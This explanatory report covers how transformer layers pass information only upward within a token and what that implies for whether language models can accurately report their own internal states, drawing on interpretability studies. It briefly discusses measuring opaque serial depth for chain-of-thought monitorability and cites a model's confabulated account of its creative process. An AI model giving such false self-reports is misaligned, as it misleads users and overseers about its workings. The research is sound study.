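# The absence of within-token feedback in transformers and what it means for self-report

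## What happens inside a transformer when it produces one token?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most of today's large language models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computation goes once through a fixed stack of layers, and no layer sends anything back to an earlier one during that pass. This is the absence of within-token feedback. One theory of conscious access holds that information in the brain becomes reportable when it enters a "global workspace", a hub that many brain processes can read, and neuroscientists tie that workspace closely to looping, recurrent activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that those loops have no direct counterpart in a transformer.

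When asked how it reached an answer, a language model usually gives a fluent account. Whether that account could be based on the model's actual computation depends partly on which results can reach which layers, so this report first explains how a transformer produces a token.

### One prompt, followed upward

If each word in the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" is one token, the prompt has nine token positions. The model runs its full stack of layers at every position, and the run at position 9 should end with a high score for "Austin".

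The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking up the token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, the paper's example of a large transformer, has 96 layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes a more recent example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 43 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

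At the start, the vector at position 9 encodes little more than the word "is". A model with no layers would have to predict the next word from that vector alone, so it could at best learn which words tend to follow which (Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack"). Almost anything can follow "is", so the information that makes "Austin" likely has to reach position 9 from earlier in the text.

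Attention brings information from earlier positions to position 9. Each layer starts with an attention step, in which several heads work in parallel. At position 9, a head multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query. Two other matrices turn the vector at each of positions 1 to 9 into a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that, roughly, the query represents the information a token needs, the key represents what a token offers, and the value represents the content it contributes. The head compares the query with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. If the key at "Dallas" matches best, most of the information the head carries over comes from "Dallas". Position 9 can receive information from "capital" at position 2 in this way, but position 2 can't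 receive information from "Dallas" at position 8, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

The second step in each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which many papers call a feed-forward network (FFN). It expands the vector at one position into a larger set of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. It has no access to other positions. Researchers often interpret the MLP as a memory, in which some weights detect a pattern in the vector and others add the information that goes with it. For example, if a vector combines "state" and "Dallas", an MLP might add something that stands for Texas. Large current models often split the MLP into many "experts" and send each token through only some of them, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, but each expert still works on one position at a time.

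Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a whole layer is then two lines:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\left(X_{\leq i}^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

The symbol $X_{\leq i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ after layer $l-1$. The right side of each equation must be computed before the left side, so a layer can read only what lower layers have produced.

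The plus signs matter too. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and it holds the original embedding plus the output of every step so far. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this kind of clearing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the consequence for a standard transformer: the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If a high layer is going to have any information about what a low layer did, that information must still be in the stream, either at its own position or at an earlier one. (DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps four parallel streams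 instead of one. They all run upward.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 9 by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token from them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. One complete run, from the first layer to the scores, is called a forward pass.

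Suppose the draw yields "Austin". That token is added to the text at position 10, and a new pass starts at the bottom with its embedding. The final vector at position 9 may also have given some probability to "Houston", and it may still have contained traces of how the model arrived at its answer, but none of that goes back in at the bottom.

### The key-value cache

No position can attend to later ones, so the keys and values at positions 1 to 9 stay the same whatever comes next. The software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to recompute them to process position 10. During "prefill", the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and saves a key and a value at every layer and position. During "decode", it processes one new token at a time, and at each layer it compares the new query with the saved keys and adds the new key and value to the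 cache. It doesn't save old queries, because each one is used only at its own position. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) reports that the computation for each new token grows with the length of the text, whereas without a cache it would grow with the square of the length.

The content of the cache matters for self-report. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines the entry for position $t$ at layer $\ell$ as two projections of the vector there, $k_t^{\ell} = W_K^{\ell} h_t^{\ell}$ and $v_t^{\ell} = W_V^{\ell} h_t^{\ell}$. The cache therefore holds a partial record of the model's internal state at every layer and earlier position, and later positions can use that record even when the state never appeared in the text.

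### Reading and changing activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes during a pass, including the vectors in the residual stream. Most of the evidence on self-report comes from reading or altering activations with a few techniques.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for sentiment, for example, a researcher runs the model on positive and negative sentences, records the vectors at some layer, trains the classifier to separate the two groups, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier does well, sentiment is decodable at that layer. But Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between the activations and the label. The model may not use the information. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, so researchers check for this by training the same probe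 on randomized labels.

A lens translates a vector from the middle of the stack into words. The oldest kind, the logit lens, multiplies the vector at some layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. Sorting the resulting scores gives a ranked list of tokens, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the top ones as those most closely aligned with the activation. If "Texas" ranked near the top at position 9 halfway up the stack, that would suggest the model had computed the state but not yet its capital.

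The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and in early layers this often produces nonsense. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for it. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how a small change to the vector there shifts the final layer at the same position and at all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix $J_\ell$, and the readout is

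$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. A word that scores high is one that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When they asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens turned up "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

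Activation patching can test whether an activation affects the model's output, which probes and lenses can't do because they only read activations. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the rest of the second pass continue from there. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing the output of a single MLP this way flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France", which shows that the activation mattered for the answer. Patching can miss a component's role when later components compensate for the change.

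Concept injection puts a known state into a model and then asks the model about it. In one example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study of Claude models, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt in all caps, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and treated the difference as a vector for "all caps". He then added this vector to the residual stream during an unrelated conversation in which he had told the model that someone might inject a "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. The researcher knows which concept was injected and can check the model's answer against it, whereas there is usually no independent record of a state that arises naturally.

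### When a self-report counts

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) defines a self-report as a statement that a model makes about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed under the last that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. Some of the other steps are harder to dismiss, since "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" could loosely match activations that represent elephants. Still, Comșa and Shanahan think mimicry is by far the most plausible explanation, because the training data contain many human accounts of writing poems and a model can produce another one without examining its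 own processing.

A fluent self-report therefore doesn't show that a model has access to its own states, because a model without that access could write the same paragraph. Behavioural tests can sometimes separate the two cases, and their results have been mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Song and colleagues compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to them. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. But Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

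Lindsey sets out four criteria that a description must meet before it demonstrates what he calls introspective awareness:

1. Accuracy. The description has to be true. Models fail this when they claim knowledge they don't have.
2. Grounding. The description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is correct, but training taught it to say so and it inspected nothing.
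3. Internality. The causal route from the state to the description must not run through the model's own sampled output. A model that keeps bringing up one subject under outside influence may work this out after a few sentences by reading what it wrote, and that doesn't count.
4. Metacognitive representation. The model has to represent the state as a state, before or while it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then produce "love" because of the push. The sentence is true, and nothing in the model need have registered the thought before the word came out.

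Some researchers don't require internality. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and any causal process links the two. They ran Gemini Pro 1.0 at a low temperature and asked it to estimate whether its temperature was high or low. It answered "relatively low" because its recent responses had been consistent and showed little creativity. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, but it fails Lindsey's third criterion. It is hard to see how it could have passed, since temperature acts on the scores after the last layer has finished. No layer in that pass can read the setting, which leaves a trace only in the tokens that come out.

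A person reading the transcript could make the same inference about temperature, so the stricter definition is the useful one for asking what a model can access while it computes. Experimenters can enforce it by looking only at the first token of the answer, when the model has no text of its own to draw on. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inject a concept at one of ten token positions, or at none, ask the model to name the position, and score only the first output token.

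The fourth criterion is much harder to test. Lindsey says he doesn't demonstrate metacognitive representations directly and relies instead on the form of the question. An urge to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes" when the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, so a correct "yes" suggests that something in the model registered the urge and passed that information on.

A state is reportable when the model can put it into words on request and its answer depends causally on that state. This is stricter than decodability, which requires only that an outsider can find the state with a probe or a lens. Reportability also depends on the order of the layers. Suppose "Texas" first appears two thirds of the way up the stack at position 9. The layers below that point have already run, and only those above it can still affect the token this pass will produce. If processing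 runs only upward, what can a model report about processing that is still going on?

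## What can each layer read, and what can it never read?

A model can report on processing that is still going on only if the layers that produce the report can read that processing. The two-line equation for a layer already determines which layers can. Write $F^l$ for everything layer $l$ does, attention and MLP together. The vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is then

$$x_t^{l} = F^l\left(x_1^{l-1}, x_2^{l-1}, \dots, x_t^{l-1}\right)$$

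where $x^0$ stands for the embeddings at the bottom. Every vector on the right comes from layer $l-1$, and none comes from a position after $t$.

The same equation holds one layer down, so we can replace each $x_i^{l-1}$ with a function of the vectors $x_1^{l-2}$ to $x_i^{l-2}$. Each replacement lowers the layer number by one. It never brings in a position after $t$, because $i$ was at most $t$ to begin with. If we continue down to the embeddings, the only vectors we meet on the way come from layers below $l$ and from positions up to $t$. So, leaving aside the trivial case in which the two vectors are the same one,

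$$x_t^{l} \text{ depends on } x_s^{m} \text{ only if } s \leq t \text{ and } m < l$$

Under the depth rule, a layer can read only what lower layers have produced, at its own position and at earlier ones. This rule assumes a fixed text. When the model is writing, information from higher layers can also reach lower ones through the token the model has just produced.

Under this rule, overwriting the vector at position 3 after layer 10 with random numbers leaves the vectors after layers 1 to 10 at every other position exactly the same. The rule holds for any weights, so training can't change it. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, describe the same restriction in standard transformers and add that, as a result, no component ever receives its own output.

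The rule still holds under small variations in the design. Models differ in whether they normalize vectors before or after each step, but *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that normalization works on each token's vector separately, so it moves no information between positions. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) uses a theoretical model in which a position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. In that model too, the queries, keys and values at one layer all come from the layer below.

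### The order of steps inside a layer

In the usual sequential design, the MLP in each layer reads what attention in that layer has just added. If attention copies "Dallas" to the current position, the MLP in the same layer can already look up "Texas". *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the vector index $l$ when it enters the layer, $l+0.5$ after attention and $l+1$ after the MLP.

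In a parallel design it can't. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes an open model in which each layer computes

$$x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

where LN is normalization and FF is the MLP. Both steps start from the vector that entered the layer, so the MLP has to wait until the next layer for whatever attention has just fetched. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) lists Google's PaLM as another model with this design. Developers choose it for speed: an earlier codebase gained about 15% in throughput from it, with comparable results early in training. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) suggests why it costs so little. The output of attention is small compared with the vector it joins, so the MLP receives nearly the same input either way.

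This difference exists only within a single position. In either design, the layer 4 MLP at the next token starts from that token's own vector, and nothing layer 4 did at the previous token has reached it.

Some of what a layer computes never enters the residual stream. The next layer receives an attention head's weighted sum without the weights, and the MLP's compressed output without the larger set of activations it was computed from. If a model claims that it "looked at" a certain word, no higher layer can read the attention weights that would confirm this. The claim has to be based on traces in the content the head passed on, or on a higher layer that happens to repeat the comparison.

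### Six layers and four tokens

Suppose a model with 6 layers processes a text of 4 tokens, the second of which is "Dallas". Layer 4 at token 2 adds "Texas" to the residual stream, and "Texas" appears nowhere before that. The table shows every cell that can read this addition.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 ("Dallas") | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | no | can read | can read | can read |
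| Layer 5 | no | can read | can read | can read |
| Layer 4 | no | "Texas" forms here | no | no |
| Layer 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Layer 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Layer 1 | no | no | no | no |

Six of the other 23 cells can read "Texas", all in layers 5 and 6. At token 2, layer 5 receives it directly in the stream. At tokens 3 and 4, layer 5 can attend to a key and a value computed from that same token 2 vector. Layer 6 reads the vectors that layer 5 passes on, which still contain "Texas" unless layer 5 has removed it.

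Token 1 can't read "Texas" because it comes earlier in the text. The lower cells at tokens 3 and 4 can't read it either. When layer 4 at token 3 attends to token 2, it uses a key and a value made from the vector that layer 4 received at token 2, which is the vector after layer 3. "Texas" wasn't in that vector yet.

When a model generates text, it finishes all six layers at token 2 before starting token 3, so the vector containing "Texas" already exists. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Latent Feedback* that shallow layers still can't read it, because standard attention connects positions only at the same depth. Fan and colleagues attribute this restriction to training efficiency. If low layers could read the high layers of earlier tokens, the model would have to process a training text one token at a time, whereas the standard design handles all the tokens in parallel.

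However, layer 4 at token 3 may be able to work out "Texas" again, because it has the same weights as layer 4 at token 2 and can attend to the same layer-3 vectors. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, list this repeated work as a drawback of the architecture. If a probe finds "Texas" after layer 4 at token 3 in this example, the model has computed it a second time, because the first result can't have reached that point.

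### Later tokens don't lower a state's depth

Only layers 5 and 6 are above the "Texas" state, whether at token 2 or token 4,000. A longer text gives them more positions at which to read the state, but it never makes the state available to layer 4. In general, a state that first appears after layer $m$ of an $L$-layer model has a remaining depth of $L-m$ there and at every later position.

This limitation matters when a model has to keep updating something. Fan and colleagues tested this with a random walk on a small grid. The model received a starting position and a list of moves (one step forward, turn left, turn right) and had to work out where the walker ended up. A person would write down the position and direction and change them after each move. A transformer can store the current position in its vectors, but it must write each new value at least one layer above the old value it reads,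 so after enough updates there are no layers left. The alternative is to process all the moves at once, which is hard because the effect of a step forward depends on the direction the walker is facing by then. With 10,000 training sequences of 100 moves each, the standard transformer reached 68% accuracy.

The same problem appeared with short computer programs in which the model had to track three variables through 100 statements. A four-layer transformer got 33.7% right, and doubling the number of layers raised this only to 47.4%.

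### The longest chain of steps

Each application of $F$ moves up one layer, so a chain of dependent steps from an input token to the scores for the next token has one step per layer, which makes 6 steps in the toy model and 96 in GPT-3. (Counting attention and the MLP separately doubles these numbers in the sequential design.) The length of the text doesn't change the number of steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a circuit that gets wider but never deeper as the text grows.

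They also trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, to multiply sequences of 8 to 128 elements from a finite group, where the order of the elements can matter. When the models had to answer without writing intermediate steps, accuracy stayed high only for sequences short enough to track in one pass. In models with more layers, accuracy collapsed at longer sequence lengths.

Even with a limit on the number of sequential steps, a model can apply more operations than it has layers, because one layer can combine many inputs at once. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to apply a series of reorderings to five objects and state the final order. With eight times the normal training, these models could handle up to six reorderings, but from twelve onwards they did no better than chance. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the number of layers this task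 requires must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of reorderings, so any model of fixed depth fails once there are enough reorderings.

AI safety researchers measure the longest chain to find out how much sequential reasoning a model could do without writing any of it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats a text-generating model as a series of copies of one network, joined by the tokens it produces, and measures the longest path between one readable token and the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that researchers can calculate before a model is trained. Across open-weight models, this version correlates strongly with the number of layers, with some exceptions, and it has grown slowly in recent years. Models' large gains in capability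 over that time therefore probably didn't come from much longer hidden chains.

The depth rule doesn't hold for architectures with built-in feedback. Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer lets every layer read a blend of all layers at earlier positions, and it solved the random walk with 100% accuracy. Looped designs, such as the one in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), send a hidden state through the same layers again.

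### What happens to the last layer's output

Now suppose that "Texas" forms in layer 6 of the toy model. No cell in the table can read it. Layer 6 computes the keys and values it caches from the vector that *enters* it, and there is no seventh layer to cache keys and values computed from its output. The final vector is used only to produce the scores for the next token.

Whatever the last layer adds can therefore reach the rest of the text only through the sampled token. Tirosh and colleagues describe attention and the sampled token as two channels between positions. Attention always leads upward, while the sampled token re-enters at the bottom of the stack. The token is the only way down, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 it can carry at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, though a model surely can't use all of that space for distinct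 information. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise identifies written reasoning as the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

Prompt tokens lack even the narrow channel. The model computes scores for what might follow "Dallas", but the user has already written the next word, so the software ignores those scores. At every prompt position except the last, the last layer's output therefore has no effect on what the model writes. If a researcher finds an interesting state in the last layer at "Dallas", the model can't report it unless the same information also exists in a lower layer.

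The next token is drawn outside the network. If "Austin" has a probability of 80% and "Houston" 10%, no layer in that pass can read which token will be drawn, and the random number used for the draw never enters the network.

This limits one kind of self-report. Suppose the draw produces "Houston" and the user asks why the model wrote that. The network's computation explains why "Houston" had a 10% chance. The rest of the explanation is that a random number fell in a certain range, and the model has no access to that number. If the model gives a reason for preferring Houston, it is describing a preference that its scores didn't contain.

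### Does "feedforward" mean "no introspection"?

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes transformers as deep feed-forward networks, in which computation runs from input to output without loops. Some people conclude that a language model can't introspect at all, since introspection seems to require loops.

Layer 5 at token 4 can read what layer 4 computed at token 2, even if no word of it was ever written. The model's working memory is therefore not wiped after every token, and its later statements about its thinking don't have to be guesses based on the text. This would be true even without a cache, because the software would recompute the same vectors from the same tokens and weights, apart from tiny rounding differences. The recomputed vectors would differ noticeably only in special cases, such as when the text has become too long and the software has dropped the beginning.

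Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, make a much better argument. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation, and they argue that true introspection needs unbounded recursion, meaning the system must be able to run a model of itself modelling itself, to any depth. One pass through a fixed stack of layers can't do that. They argue that writing out intermediate steps helps only in part, because the model then works on its own text and not on the processes that produced it. They list feedforward processing as one of several candidate bottlenecks, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't establish complete introspection in current models.

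The depth rule supports their premise. If a representation has to sit at least one layer above whatever it represents, a 96-layer model has room for at most 95 nested levels in one pass. But unbounded nesting is a very demanding standard, and it's doubtful that people meet it. Someone who says "I was just thinking about bread" has noticed a thought and put it into words, without simulating their own mind. Lindsey's four criteria require roughly this much. They require one part of the process to read an earlier part, which the architecture allows, but they don't require any layer to read itself.

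Defenders of machine introspection make exactly this reply, and they often add an argument about the number of routes. Information can move up at one position and then across to another, or across first and then up, or partly up, across, and up again. We can count the possibilities. To cover a distance of $d$ positions while climbing $n$ layers, a route has to divide the $d$ positions among $n$ attention steps, and the number of ways to do this is

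$$\binom{d+n-1}{n-1}$$

Information can take 56 routes from the embedding at token 1 to the top of layer 6 at token 4. If the two positions are 1,000 tokens apart, the same six layers allow about 8.5 trillion routes. For a model the size of GPT-3, the number is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The count is correct, and it is a good reason to reject the idea that the model starts from nothing at each token. But all 56 routes have six steps, and so do all 8.5 trillion. Being able to draw on an enormous number of earlier states therefore doesn't mean that the model can think more deeply as the conversation gets longer. For example, "Texas", formed in layer 4 at token 2, can reach layer 6 at token 4 by three routes, through layer 5 at token 2, 3 or 4. Having three routes makes it less likely to get lost, and each route may combine it with different information.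 But on every route, the model has only two more layers, 5 and 6, in which to do something with it.

Extra positions still help in some ways. He and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens reproduced some of the gains from written reasoning. That fits with the depth rule, because extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel. But He and colleagues prove that they can't raise a model's accuracy above the best that a fixed-depth circuit can reach on the task.

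There is also direct evidence that a pass without loops can make information widely available. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of representations, found with the J-lens, that many components in higher layers can read within a single forward pass. So the lack of loops doesn't by itself prevent a model from having states it can use and put into words. The same study found that this readable content appears only after an initial band of layers and gives way in the final layers to representations of the next word. A state that a model could report therefore tends to form partway through the layers, and later layers have to use it before the pass ends.

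The defenders' argument shows that routes exist, but not that a trained model uses them. Attention can read any earlier position, but it reads what its weights have learned to pick out, and models learn mainly to predict text. A model could have trillions of routes from a state to its answer and still give no accurate report of that state. People who say "feedforward, therefore no introspection" are wrong about the architecture, but may be right about a particular model or state. The layer where a state forms also matters in every case. If "Texas" forms in layer 5 of the toy model, only layer 6 can use it, at this token and at every later one.

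## What happens when an intermediate result arrives too late?

An intermediate result such as "Texas" is useful only if the layers above it can use it. To complete "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", a model has to look up that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity because it connects the two facts but does not appear in the prompt. Earlier research suggests that the model stores each fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. The second lookup can therefore work only if the layers that store the fact about Austin are above the layer where Texas appears.

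*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a model that holds the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10. By the time layer 20 produces the intermediate result, layer 10 has already run. Layer 10 runs again at the next token, but under the depth rule it can't read layer 20's earlier output. So the model could answer "Which state contains Dallas?" and "What is the capital of Texas?" separately and still fail when it has to combine them.

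They also estimate how often this should happen. If a model stores each fact once and spreads its facts evenly over the layers, two facts are in the right order half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% if order is the only obstacle. Three facts would be in order one time in six. They treat 50% as a lower bound because a model may store some facts in several places, and then only one copy of the second fact has to be in a high enough layer.

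Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts, and they found a substantial gap in several models. The gap doesn't show whether these errors come from the order in which the layers compute the steps, so researchers have to examine the layers to find out.

### Two lookups in one pass

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues did this with six open models, two each from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, which are now several generations old. The models had between 6.9 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's weights). The researchers built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge and Yoko Ono is the answer.

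A model can correctly complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without identifying John Lennon as the performer, for instance because it links "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono. So for each model, the researchers removed the questions that it still answered correctly with a piece missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". That left more than 70,000 questions per model. From these they drew one group of questions that the model got right and for which it also knew the first fact, and another that it got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly. Each group had between 172 and 656 questions.

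The researchers looked for Lennon and Ono in the activations with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to decode them. They inserted the vector from one position and layer into a second prompt, in place of an "x" at the end of a list with entries like "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The model then continued the list with a description of whatever the vector encoded. If at least one of three continuations named John Lennon, the bridge entity, they counted him as present at that layer.

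When LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, went on to answer correctly, the bridge first appeared at the word "Imagine", at layer 8.9 on average. Information about it reached the last word, "is", at around layer 10, and Yoko Ono became decodable there at around layer 13.5. The researchers detected the transfer between the two words partly by blocking attention between them, seven layers at a time, and checking whether the answer changed. The table gives the average layers for all six models, with right answers first and wrong answers second.

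| Model (number of layers) | Bridge appears at the source entity | Information reaches the last word | Answer appears at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
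| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

When the models answered correctly, the three stages always came in the expected order of bridge, transfer, and answer. The pattern for wrong answers was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The bridge appeared later than it did for correct answers in only four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was just 0.2 layers.

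The transfer shows a clearer difference, happening earlier in wrong answers in five of the six models. In three of those five, it happened on average before the bridge had formed. In LLaMA 3 70B, the last word received its information at about layer 20, but the bridge didn't appear until layer 29. If individual questions follow the same pattern, the last word receives something like "the performer of Imagine" before the model has resolved that phrase to Lennon.

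Biran and colleagues used different tests for right and wrong answers, which weakens this comparison. For right answers, they counted a connection as critical if blocking it stopped the model from giving the right answer. For wrong answers, they counted it as critical if blocking it changed the output text at all. The second test is easier to pass, so it could by itself produce lower layer numbers for wrong answers.

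In 33% to 65% of the cases answered wrongly, depending on the model, Patchscopes still found the correct answer at the last word. Some of these findings may be artefacts, because a vector passes through more layers after researchers insert it into the second prompt, and those layers could complete the lookup. But where the correct answer was already present, the second lookup had worked and later layers favoured another candidate, so a late bridge is at most part of the explanation for those failures.

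### Feeding a late result back in

If the bridge comes too late for some layers to use, inserting it below those layers should correct the answer. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They ran a question once and recorded the vector at a high layer. Then they ran the same question again, replaced the vector at a lower layer in the same position with the recorded one, and let the rest of the pass continue as usual. This gave the low layers information that normally exists only after they have finished, so the researchers were manually supplying the feedback that a transformer lacks.

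Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. In the four LLaMA models, it worked slightly better at the last word than at "Imagine". The maps for LLaMA 2 13B show that it worked best at the last word when vectors from high layers were inserted into low ones. This fits the idea that the second lookup needed layers that had already run.

However, these percentages count a failure as rescued if *any* pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source lies above the target, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. For LLaMA 3 8B, at least one pair worked for 47% of the failures at the last word, but nobody knows in advance which one. Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already right, but the same rule inflates this figure, because only one pair per question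 had to leave the answer right.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the rescues, because the model had to produce one particular name. But with so many attempts per question, some could succeed just because the disturbance weakens the wrong candidate and a correct answer that was already present becomes the output. Biran and colleagues describe the rates as a potential and say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions. The rescues support the idea that some failures are a matter of timing, but they don't show how many.

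### Arithmetic in order

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides better evidence of order, from newer models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Solving it takes three steps, which give 21, 42 and 49, and each step after the first uses the previous result. The model answered correctly, and the researchers used the J-lens to follow the three numbers at the final position.

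None of the numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the layers. Then all three rose in the ranking together. At about 71% depth, 21 ranked first. The number 42 did so about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers report that activation patching identified the same depths as important for the answer.

When 21 reached first place, 29% of the layers remained, and when 42 did, about 21% remained. If each further step took another 8% of the layers, the model would have had room for one or two steps after 42. This is a rough estimate from a single prompt, and the model may be able to use a number before it ranks first. But it suggests that even a model with many layers can run out of them quickly.

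Numbers that appear in the right order could still be a by-product that the model never uses. The researchers tested this with questions like "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for which the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the answer matching the new concept the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

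The vector for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the experiment would swap the answer along with the animal. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and varied the depth of each swap. If the vector did contain the answer, both kinds of swap should work at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier. So, at least in the successful trials, the model used the spider before it had the number of legs. A swap above the layers that turn an animal into a number of legs would come too late, as would a bridge that forms there.

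### When the answer comes before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work through the steps in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and LLaMA 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-step questions that the models answered correctly. The final answer often became decodable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. Where they could decode both in LLaMA, this happened on 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

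The depth rule allows an answer to form in a lower layer than the bridge, but if one really does, the model can't have derived it from that bridge and must have found it another way. Liu and colleagues suggest that the low layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in higher layers then extracts what fits the question. They compare the early recall to intuition.

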